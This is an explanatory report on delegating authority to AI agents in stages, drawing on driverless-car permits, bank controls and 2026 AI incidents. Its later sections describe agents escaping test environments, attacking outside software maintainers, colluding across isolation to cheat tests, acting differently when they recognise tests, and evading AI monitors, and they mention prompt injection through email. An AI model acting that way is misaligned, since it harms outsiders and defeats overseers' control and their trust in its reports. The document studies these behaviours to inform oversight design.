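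*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units for newborn babies, by contrast gives weak evidence against selective checking. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. But units that did no double-checks had no clear increase in those odds, and it is hard to see why checking some drugs would be worse than checking none. Units that already had many errors may have introduced checks for the riskiest drugs, or units that checked selectively may have been more willing to report mistakes.

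The European regulation on trading algorithms has one independent human check reserved for exceptional circumstances. It applies when a firm wants to send an order that an automatic limit has blocked. The risk management function must verify the case, and a designated person must authorise it. The override must be temporary and for a specific trade. By contrast, Citigroup's trader dismissed more than 600 soft blocks without asking anyone.

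## Driverless cars and AI agents receive authority in stages, 2014 to 2026

Citigroup's hard blocks stopped most of a mistaken order because they enforced a preset limit on order size. No single numerical limit can cover all the dangers of city traffic, so California grants authority over driverless cars in stages, starting with a person at the wheel. Banks and AI developers now do something similar with AI agents, but they publish much less about the results.

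### California's three permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for testing self-driving cars with a human driver since September 2014. It added two types of driverless permit in April 2018.

| Permit | What the company may do | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Run the car in autonomous mode while a trained employee sits ready to take over | Earlier tests in controlled conditions, driver training, $5 million of insurance or an equivalent |
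| Driverless testing | Run the car with nobody at the wheel | Controlled tests that match the intended roads and weather, remote staff with a link to the car, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters |
| Deployment | Offer the car or its rides to the public | A summary of test miles and collisions, a data recorder, the company's statement that tests have satisfied it that the car is safe |

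A company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. Each driverless permit covers only the kinds of road, speeds and weather that the company has declared, so a car with a permit for clear weather is not allowed to drive in snow.

The 2018 rules set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. The company argues that its car is ready, and the DMV decides whether it agrees. In April 2025 the DMV proposed requiring at least 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. This would stop companies from skipping a stage but would prove little about safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles, while American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles.

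### Cruise loses its driverless permits

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video of the first impact but not of the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, but had not told the officials what it showed.

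Cruise fell from the top stage to the bottom, keeping only its permit to test with a driver. It never resumed driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The DMV had first tried a milder measure in August 2023, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

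### Waymo loses the freeway

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, lost a smaller part of its authority. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), a week later its cars were still running on city streets and providing more than half a million rides a week.

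The different responses fit the distinction between competence and loyalty. Waymo's cars had failed to recognise a closed freeway, which is fairly weak evidence of how they handle a junction in the city. The DMV accused Cruise of withholding evidence, and that cast doubt on everything else the company had reported. A regulator that relies on a company's own account of its tests cannot easily withdraw only part of its trust in that account.

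Partial revocation also makes it easier for a regulator to act early. If California's only option had been to close Waymo's whole service, it might have hesitated to do so over an incident without injuries.

### What 275 million miles would show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, 12.5 years.

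By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million driverless miles, nearly equal to Kalra and Paddock's figure. However, their figure is for miles driven without a death, and they counted every death regardless of who was to blame. Waymo's miles include at least two deaths by that count. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo car and died after a second vehicle struck him.

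Even if there were no other deaths, two in 270 million miles would give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. So the mileage alone is not yet enough to show that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, although nothing in the record suggests a higher one. Estimating a rate of 1.09 to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

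Injuries are far more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up faster. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, Waymo would have had 180. Chance alone could plausibly move Waymo's figure to between about 154 and 206, which would still be a reduction of 79 to 85 per cent, so luck is a poor explanation for the result.

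The comparison could still be wrong in other ways. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same streets, including unreported crashes. The average also combines many versions of the software. Most of the miles come from slower roads, since Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The 82 per cent figure is strong evidence for letting the cars stay on city streets, and it does not conflict with California's decision to remove them from freeways.

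### What banks let agents do

AI agents in banks have no public record like Waymo's. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* contains some of the few published results, from a fraud-detection agent at an unnamed international bank. The bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day across payments, cards and digital banking. The agent proposes rules for spotting fraud, and the bank's fraud analysts must approve each new rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20 per cent in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier.

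The agent may have caused part of that fall, but the bank gives no comparison with similar accounts that did not use the agent's rules. Fraudsters may also have changed their methods or moved to other banks. The arrangement is still sensible, because a single rule applies to a huge number of payments, and an analyst who spends an hour checking one rule is in effect checking every transaction it will ever block.

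Named banks have disclosed less:

- DBS, a Singapore bank, has begun building a central system for controlling agents that help to prepare credit memos and serve customers.
- JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken of deploying agents during 2026 that can run by themselves for hours. Waldron added that longer-running agents were not ready for corporate use because of security concerns.
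- BMO and Amalgamated Bank are working with the technology company FIS and the AI developer Anthropic on an agent for investigating financial crime. According to GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, Amalgamated says that human investigators will keep the authority to decide, including on whether to file a report of suspicious activity.

In all of these cases where a bank has described the division of work, the agent gathers evidence or drafts something and a person decides. Similarly, one insurer receives about 4,000 requests a month for a preliminary view of a client, and an AI system now drafts each assessment for underwriters to review. Drafting takes the system about 45 seconds, while staff used to take between one and three days. Staff can sustain this only if reviewing a draft takes much less time than writing one, but when review is that quick, they may stop reading carefully.

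JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, sets out the controls the bank is building for more capable agents. It recommends sorting actions by their consequences, how easy they are to reverse, how sensitive they are and whether they affect people outside the bank. Some actions would be forbidden, and others would need approval from one or two people. An agent would have access only to what its task requires, and the bank would keep enough records to reconstruct who authorised an action and within what limits. Staff could halt an agent or revoke its access. Occasional spot checks may be enough for lower-risk systems.

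Much of this resembles Canara Bank's system, including the checking of small decisions afterwards and large ones beforehand. The promotion rule is missing here too. JPMorgan advises firms to review how often people approve, change or override an agent's work and to adjust oversight accordingly, but it does not specify what results would let an agent act without approval. It describes many of these practices as new and unevenly adopted, which is a fair reason to avoid fixed rules for the whole industry, though a bank could still write down a rule for its own agents.

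### What supervisors expect

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators internationally but has no power to bind banks. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft published in June, recommends matching human oversight to each system's risk and autonomy. Under the closest oversight, a person approves every decision. With other systems, a person steps in only when needed, such as when a chatbot detects that a customer is frustrated. For highly autonomous agents, people mainly set the boundaries within which the agent acts. The draft also recommends kill switches and a way for customers to appeal.

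An agent may take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The FSB accepts that people cannot watch every step as it happens, and suggests that other AI systems monitor agents and alert staff, who remain accountable. It is stricter about agents that carry out financial transactions. Transactions above a certain value should need approval from one or two people, and the bank should restrict the agents' direct access to payment systems and record every transaction.

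The FSB's draft contains part of a rule for giving AI agents more authority, but it does not specify how good their results must be. Under the draft, banks should preferably define acceptable performance before they see the results. They may restrict an agent's contact with outside systems until they are confident that it can act safely, and they can confine it to lower-risk work if its results are disappointing. They should also define what would trigger a move from one form of oversight to another.

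In one of its cases, a bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to do better than the older model. In tests it did not do so consistently, its results were less stable than the bank had hoped, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. By contrast, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office adopted a new risk model in 2012, and the change also removed a breach of the office's limits.

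The FSB's final version came out in October. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes stronger recommendations on agents, including clear risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", a phrase JPMorgan had objected to in July, and warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The change matters for staged delegation because a bank that thinks of agents as employees may assume that an agent that does well at one task will show ordinary common sense at the next.

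National supervisors have taken different routes:

- In Britain, the FCA has said that it does not plan special rules for AI and relies on existing duties, including the personal responsibility of senior managers. A parliamentary committee criticised this in January 2026 as waiting to see what happens. The FCA also runs a scheme in which firms can test AI in live markets with its support.
- The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that would cover agents at all financial institutions. Another Singapore agency followed in January 2026 with a voluntary framework for agents in any industry, which recommends limiting their tools and requiring human approval at important checkpoints.
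- American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk, in April 2026. According to GOLDAi, a footnote leaves generative and agentic AI outside the new guidance because the technology is changing so quickly. Banks must rely on their general risk management, and the regulators plan to ask for public comments.

GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses a commercial interest in controls for agents, including a pending patent application. Even so, it is strange that American banks have detailed guidance for a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will default, but not for an agent that could act on the estimate.

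Supervisors seem right to emphasise being able to stop an agent. Knight Capital's losses show how expensive it can be when a firm isn't prepared to stop an automated system. Stephen T, an independent respondent to the FSB, cites a 2026 survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which asked 230 American banking professionals which AI risk their institution was least prepared for. Thirty-four per cent chose kill-switch protocols and 38 per cent chose reporting an AI failure to regulators.

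### A ladder for each skill

Researchers have proposed more explicit levels of authority than the banks have published. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) describes four. The last column shows how they would apply to a hypothetical agent that handles refunds.

| Level | What the agent may do | Refund of 40 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Draft an action, never carry it out | The agent drafts the refund, and staff deal with the customer themselves |
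| Assist | Act after a person approves the draft | An employee reads the draft and clicks to approve |
| Autonomous, sampled | Act alone while a person checks a fraction of cases | The agent pays, and an employee later looks at one refund in 20 |
| Full | Act alone, subject to later audit | The agent pays, and auditors can examine the records |

Larsen and Moghaddam attach the level of authority to a skill rather than to the agent. A sales agent might have full authority to judge whether a potential customer is worth pursuing but only be allowed to draft contract terms for a person to consider. Assessments of American surgical residents work the same way, since a resident trusted with gallbladders is not automatically trusted with a thyroid. Some actions, such as legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold, always need approval, however well the agent has done elsewhere.

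Only a person can raise a level. A simple program with fixed rules can lower one automatically after a serious decline in performance, and the agents themselves cannot edit the levels. To enforce the levels, the company lets only one component contact outside systems such as the payment processor. Before each action, ordinary code in that component looks up the skill's level in a protected file. An agent that misreads or ignores its instructions still cannot pay a refund if that skill's level is shadow.

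The check covers the skill but not the content of the action, so an agent with full authority to send emails could send a confidential file to the wrong person. Larsen and Moghaddam also warn that an attacker could hide instructions in an incoming email. If the system copies those instructions into the company's shared files, they may affect every agent that reads the files, so several skills with good separate records could fail together.

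Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 cases a week, and an employee needs two minutes to check one. Checking every case at the assist level takes 33 hours a week, while checking one in 20 at the sampled level takes less than two. But if ten of the 1,000 refunds are wrong, there is a 60 per cent chance that the week's sample contains none of them (0.95¹⁰). After six weeks, the chance of having missed every error falls below 5 per cent, but by then the agent has paid about 60 wrong refunds. A shop can tolerate 60 wrong refunds but not 60 wrong contracts, so the amount at stake should determine the highest level a skill can reach.

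Larsen and Moghaddam do not specify what results should move a skill up to greater autonomy. They suggest that a company judge its progress mainly by how long a skill takes to reach full autonomy, and check this against how often performance declines and how often staff have to undo changes. Measuring speed is risky because a manager who looks good when agents are promoted quickly has an incentive similar to that of a loan officer whose bonus grows with lending.

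Other ladders are similar but less exact. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also has four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act within policy limits. Progress depends on "demonstrated reliability", but the paper sets no numerical threshold for it. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels for medicine. An AI system first flags problems, then recommends actions that a clinician reviews, and finally takes a limited part in defined tasks under continued supervision. The ladder deliberately stops short of independence because the errors that matter most in medicine may be too rare to affect a system's average score.

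### Permission that can lapse

On any of these ladders, a skill keeps its level until a person or a program changes it. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe a permission that the system works out again before each action. They call the set of permitted actions a delegation envelope. An action falls inside it only if four conditions probably hold: the agent has understood the request, its evidence is acceptable, it is following an approved method, and it has the authority to act. In simplified form, the agent may take action a if

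P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is how serious the action is, and α is the required level of confidence, which rises or stays the same as actions become more serious.

One example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting has moved. It may act alone on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200. It must use the current travel policy and seat information less than 15 minutes old. Within those limits it can place a temporary hold on a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It has to ask a person about an international trip.

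Suppose, with invented thresholds, that a hold requires 90 per cent confidence and a purchase 99 per cent. If the agent is 98 per cent sure of each of the four conditions, and they are independent, its confidence that all of them are met is 0.98⁴, or about 92 per cent, so it may place the hold but not buy the ticket. If the seat information then becomes too old and confidence in the evidence drops to 80 per cent, the agent's overall confidence falls to about 75 per cent. Its permission to place a hold then lapses without anyone having to notice the problem and demote it. The permission returns once the agent has fetched new information.

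Armesto and Kolb also add conditions on the whole sequence of actions, such as separation of duties and a limit on total risk, because individually harmless actions can be dangerous in combination. The limit on total risk could catch an agent that made 50 small payments to avoid the approval needed for a large one, as a bank catches a loan split among three firms.

The main difficulty is finding a reliable source for the probability. An agent that estimates its own confidence gives itself more authority when it is overconfident. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have their facts wrong. The envelope is safer when ordinary software can test its conditions, such as whether a fare is below a cap or a file is less than 15 minutes old. It is much harder to test whether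 the agent has understood what the traveller wanted.

Unlike the ladder, the envelope depends on confidence in a single action, and a poor record over the past month need not affect it. A company could use both, with the ladder setting the highest authority a skill can have and the envelope withholding that authority in particular cases. Tomašev and colleagues offer a useful guide for setting either one. Tasks require less trust in the agent when someone can easily verify and reverse the results, while sending an external email, deleting a database or making a trade calls for stricter limits.

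No trial has compared any of these designs with another way of controlling agents. Larsen and Moghaddam's position paper uses a made-up customer file. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their framework with an email agent but do not evaluate it, and Armesto and Kolb propose measurements for others to make. Sprung's design, in which software outside the model must authorise each regulated action, has a working prototype that meets its own specification, but she reports no comparison with other systems. A bank could run such a trial fairly cheaply by randomly assigning routine cases to different levels of review, much as the American car lender did with its underwriters.

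### From research to staff to the public

OpenAI applies stages to whole models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and another before it moves from staff use to public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As with the file an aircraft manufacturer submits for early approval, the party asking for authority has to supply the reasons for granting it.

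The step from research to staff use should have its own review because an agent inside the company may be able to reach valuable code and computers. An agent can also do harm before it is approved for staff use. The Express Tribune reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test environment can keep early mistakes small, as a junior loan officer's first lending limit does, but only if the agent cannot get out of it.

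OpenAI has therefore tightened the lowest stage as well. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, not counting the time before someone gives that order.

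OpenAI imposes these reviews on itself, since American law does not require a licence to release a model. At Vogtle, by contrast, the NRC set the tests and Southern Nuclear judged the results itself.

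## Which of the older safeguards carry over to AI systems

Banks, regulators and AI developers are granting authority to AI agents in stages, using safeguards designed for people or for machines that change slowly. Each safeguard relied on something that a loan officer or a jet engine had without anyone having to arrange it. AI agents lack some of these properties, but they also have others that no branch manager had.

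| Safeguard | What it relied on | Does an AI agent supply it? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | The agent that earned the record also handles the next case | Only until the next update, and only if it behaves the same way in tests and in use | Authority tied to one version, with new tests after each change |
| Career and penalties | Fear of losing a job, a bond or a reputation | No | Liability for the people and firms behind the agent |
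| Separation of duties | Parties with different interests and information | Not reliably, especially between copies of one model | Checks by ordinary software, or by someone with separate data |
| Human checkpoint | A reviewer with time to read each case | No, because agents act too often and too fast | Automatic checks on routine actions, and people for the few that matter most |
| Revocation | Somebody notices a problem and can withdraw authority | Yes, and faster than with people, if somebody is watching | Constant monitoring and rehearsed shutdowns |

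### A record that an update can erase

A branch manager with ten good years behind him will be much the same person next week, so his record is a reasonable guide to how he will act. But a developer can replace an AI model overnight and keep its name, passwords and place in the company's systems, so the old model's record may not be a good guide to how the new one will behave.

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.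 In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI's researchers then checked whether other models would do the same. They put eight models through 100 simulated security exercises, each with a clearly stated target, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Each developer's models appear below roughly from older to newer.

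| Model | Runs | Tried to attack an outsider | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
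| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

A company would have been badly wrong to promote GPT-5.5 for its clean record and extend that promotion to its successors. Demoting Mythos 5 and applying the same limit to Mythos 5.1 might have been too strict. The rate moved in both directions between versions, so one version's record does not even show whether the next will be safer or more dangerous.

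The reasons in the last column matter as much as the attack rates. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, like those that stopped Mythos 5 when it could not open an account. Its record therefore doesn't show what it would do if an attack were practical. Opus 5 attacked in 1 per cent of runs, but it usually stopped because the attack was outside its task, which is arguably a better sign.

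Even for Opus 5.5, with no attack in 300 runs, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the attack rate. The true bound is higher, because the researchers ran each of the 100 scenarios three times and repeats of one scenario are not independent.

American aviation regulators approved an engine only with particular modifications and procedures, and the same rule would suit AI models. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) proposes that an agent should not automatically keep its authority when its model, instructions, tools or memory change. The system would identify which evidence the change affects, and the agent would keep only the authority that the remaining evidence supports. Shajari has tested this only in simulated trading. It would also be expensive for a company whose supplier updates its model every month,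 although the company could retest only the affected skills.

### One fault in every copy

Branch managers have different weaknesses, so if one of a bank's 1,000 managers lends to fraudsters, the others probably do not. If the bank instead runs 1,000 copies of one model, the copies all share the same weaknesses, and anyone who finds a way to deceive one can try it on the rest. This is the common-cause failure that worried engine regulators, on a much larger scale.

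Copies of a model share tendencies but do not act identically. Mythos 5 exceeded its task in about a fifth of AISI's original runs. Different models also share faults. Six of the eight models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested tried to attack an outsider at least once, and the six came from two competing developers, so buying from a second supplier gives less protection than it appears to.

Shared faults also have advantages. What a company learns from one copy of an AI system applies to all of them, so 1,000 copies can build in a day a record that would take one loan officer years. The company can also correct every copy at once, whereas a bank with 1,000 managers making the same mistake has to persuade each one to stop.

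### Behaviour during a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in use as it did in the test. People often behave differently when they are being assessed. Swiss loan officers, for example, inflated their ratings under review. AI models can now sometimes recognise a test, so they may also behave differently in use.

In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects the limits it has been given. This happened far more often with Anthropic's newer models, which also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer models respecting the limits of a task better and how much from their being better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent attack rate, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack a real person, because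 in 89 per cent of runs it correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Mythos 5 attacked a real person in July while stating that the person was part of the simulation, so a model can do harm even when it believes nothing is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence whatever the model states about its surroundings. Good behaviour deserves less credit, as in Sobel's model of the patient enemy, because an AI system that has recognised the test would produce the same record as one that respects the limits.

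Examinations carry over badly for another reason. Reactor operators sit a written paper, but a model's answers to questions can be a poor guide to what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its own work, just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The more they added, the more often the model answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when they let it continue its task, it carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

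Five other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions, including GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, which had almost never attacked in the 100 exercises. In the replay, these models took over a plan that Mythos 5 had already half carried out, and abandoning such a plan may be harder than not starting it. For three of the five, the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so the finding depends partly on the wording of the question. Even so, a high score on questions about right and wrong would be weak grounds for promoting a model.

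### Nothing to lose

The Medici could ruin a factor and the Midland Bank could cancel a manager's authority to sign, but a model has no salary, pension or local reputation to lose. Shajari separates the controls that software can reproduce from those it cannot. Separation of duties can become independent approval, and written procedures can become rules that a program enforces. Professional pride, fear for one's career and the judgement that leads an employee to hold back in an unusual situation have no direct equivalent in software.

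An AI agent also has fewer of the usual motives for misconduct, such as bribes or relatives who need loans. In AISI's investigation, the temptation was to complete the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking not. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, though they had no access to the training data and call their evidence indirect. A loan officer whose bonus depends on volume finds reasons to approve loans in much the same way.

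If the agent cannot be punished, the penalty has to fall on someone who can change its behaviour. California already does this by requiring companies to have insurance before they test driverless cars. In effect, the company posts a bond, as a trading company's employees once had to. It is harder to decide who should pay when an office agent causes harm. The developer trained the model, the bank chose its limits and an employee may have clicked "approve". If the law puts most of the blame on the employee, the developer and the bank have much less reason to make the agent safer, and the employee is liable for a decision that took two seconds. Liability should fall on whoever controls the model and its limits, usually the developer and the bank.

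### Checks that need independent parties

Separation of duties works because a trader who wants to hide a loss must persuade a settlement clerk to help, and the clerk has a career to protect and might report it. A company can easily have one AI agent propose actions and another approve them, but making the two agents independent is much harder.

Two-person rules assume that an accomplice is hard to find. In the incident that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI learned that AI agents can find one easily. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated inside OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a large number of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate. The agents shared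 methods of cheating on their assigned tests, and some risked failing their own task to help the rest. Most had the same problem, and they cooperated without being bribed or threatened.

Many developers use one AI model to monitor another, and this check can fail even without collusion between the models. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident, because the agent's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. Société Générale's staff made the same error when they asked Jérôme Kerviel to explain his own alerts. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

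A reviewer still needs information that the agent did not supply, which is the safeguard that would have exposed Nick Leeson. If an AI agent reports that it has paid an invoice, the reviewer should check the bank account and ignore the agent's summary. Ordinary software is often the most independent check available, because a program that rejects payments above a limit does not share the model's biases and cannot be persuaded to make an exception.

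### What people do with approval requests

The usual answer to doubts about an agent is to have a person approve its actions. There was little evidence on how well this works until 2026, but there is now a fair amount, and most of it is discouraging.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user's permission before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them programming work in a test environment. In each session, it replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more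 requests.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. In the published figures, people stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to justify a change to its default settings. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them, and people guarding their own work would probably take more care. But the practice environment doesn't easily explain the decline during a session, because it was equally artificial at the start.

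Human reviewers did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and files. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through 40.3 per cent of those seven. A model reviewing the actions instead did no better, letting through about 46 per cent.

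Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the contrast. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, and more than a third were bad, so they had reason to stay alert. They also knew what they had asked for, and they needed that knowledge to spot an agent doing something extra. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among dozens of dull ones, which is closer to what a bank's reviewer would face.

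Yan also tried letting people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each category they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". These rules gave the weakest protection, and 60 per cent of the unwanted actions went through. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the rules mostly sent decisions back to them instead of limiting the AI system's authority. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

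When approval requests become a burden, people switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

People can approve an AI agent's actions automatically and still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, much as a senior surgeon stays in the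 room while a trainee operates.

These findings undermine JPMorgan Chase's advice to adjust oversight partly by how often people approve an agent's work. As *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A bank that promotes an agent after 1,000 approvals in a row may be giving it more authority because its reviewer is worn out. The bank could test for this by inserting a few deliberately bad proposals, as Anthropic did, and counting only the approvals of reviewers who catch them.

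It seems better to have people review fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a person reviewed just those, 1,000 actions would produce eight requests, few enough to read properly. However, the estimate comes from Anthropic's own model, which was given each action in isolation, and a series of reversible steps can still do lasting harm. Tomašev and colleagues argue that firms need to establish how many agents one person can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes, a number that managers of people have long had to estimate.

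### What no branch manager could offer

So far the comparison has been unfavorable to AI agents, but they also allow forms of evidence that were unavailable to earlier principals.

The most striking difference is that an AI system can be put through the same situation repeatedly. In their replay, Järviniemi and colleagues ran each model through the same moment 225 times, 25 times at each of nine levels of information. This let them separate what a model knew from what it did with that knowledge, which no audit of a bank manager has done. Lorenzo de' Medici could not test Tommaso Portinari this way to see when he would stop lending to the duke. The runs were safe because a simulator supplied the replies and nothing reached the real internet.

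Testing in bulk also helps with repairs, because it can show what a repair has broken as well as what it has fixed. A bank that retrains a manager after a bad loan rarely discovers which good habits he has lost. Apollo Research, a British safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with invented examples. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but let through about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught.

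Shadow running is also cheap. A bank can give an agent the same loan applications as its staff each day and compare the answers. Because the applications are real, they contain no artificial details that could reveal a test. Shadow running works best for single decisions. An agent that takes 200 steps needs to see the result of each one, so someone has to simulate the results, and the agent may detect the simulation.

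Records of an AI system's work can be far more complete than an opinion book, and they can be searched on a scale no bank could have matched by rereading its managers' letters. After its models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of their work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents already known and no others as serious.

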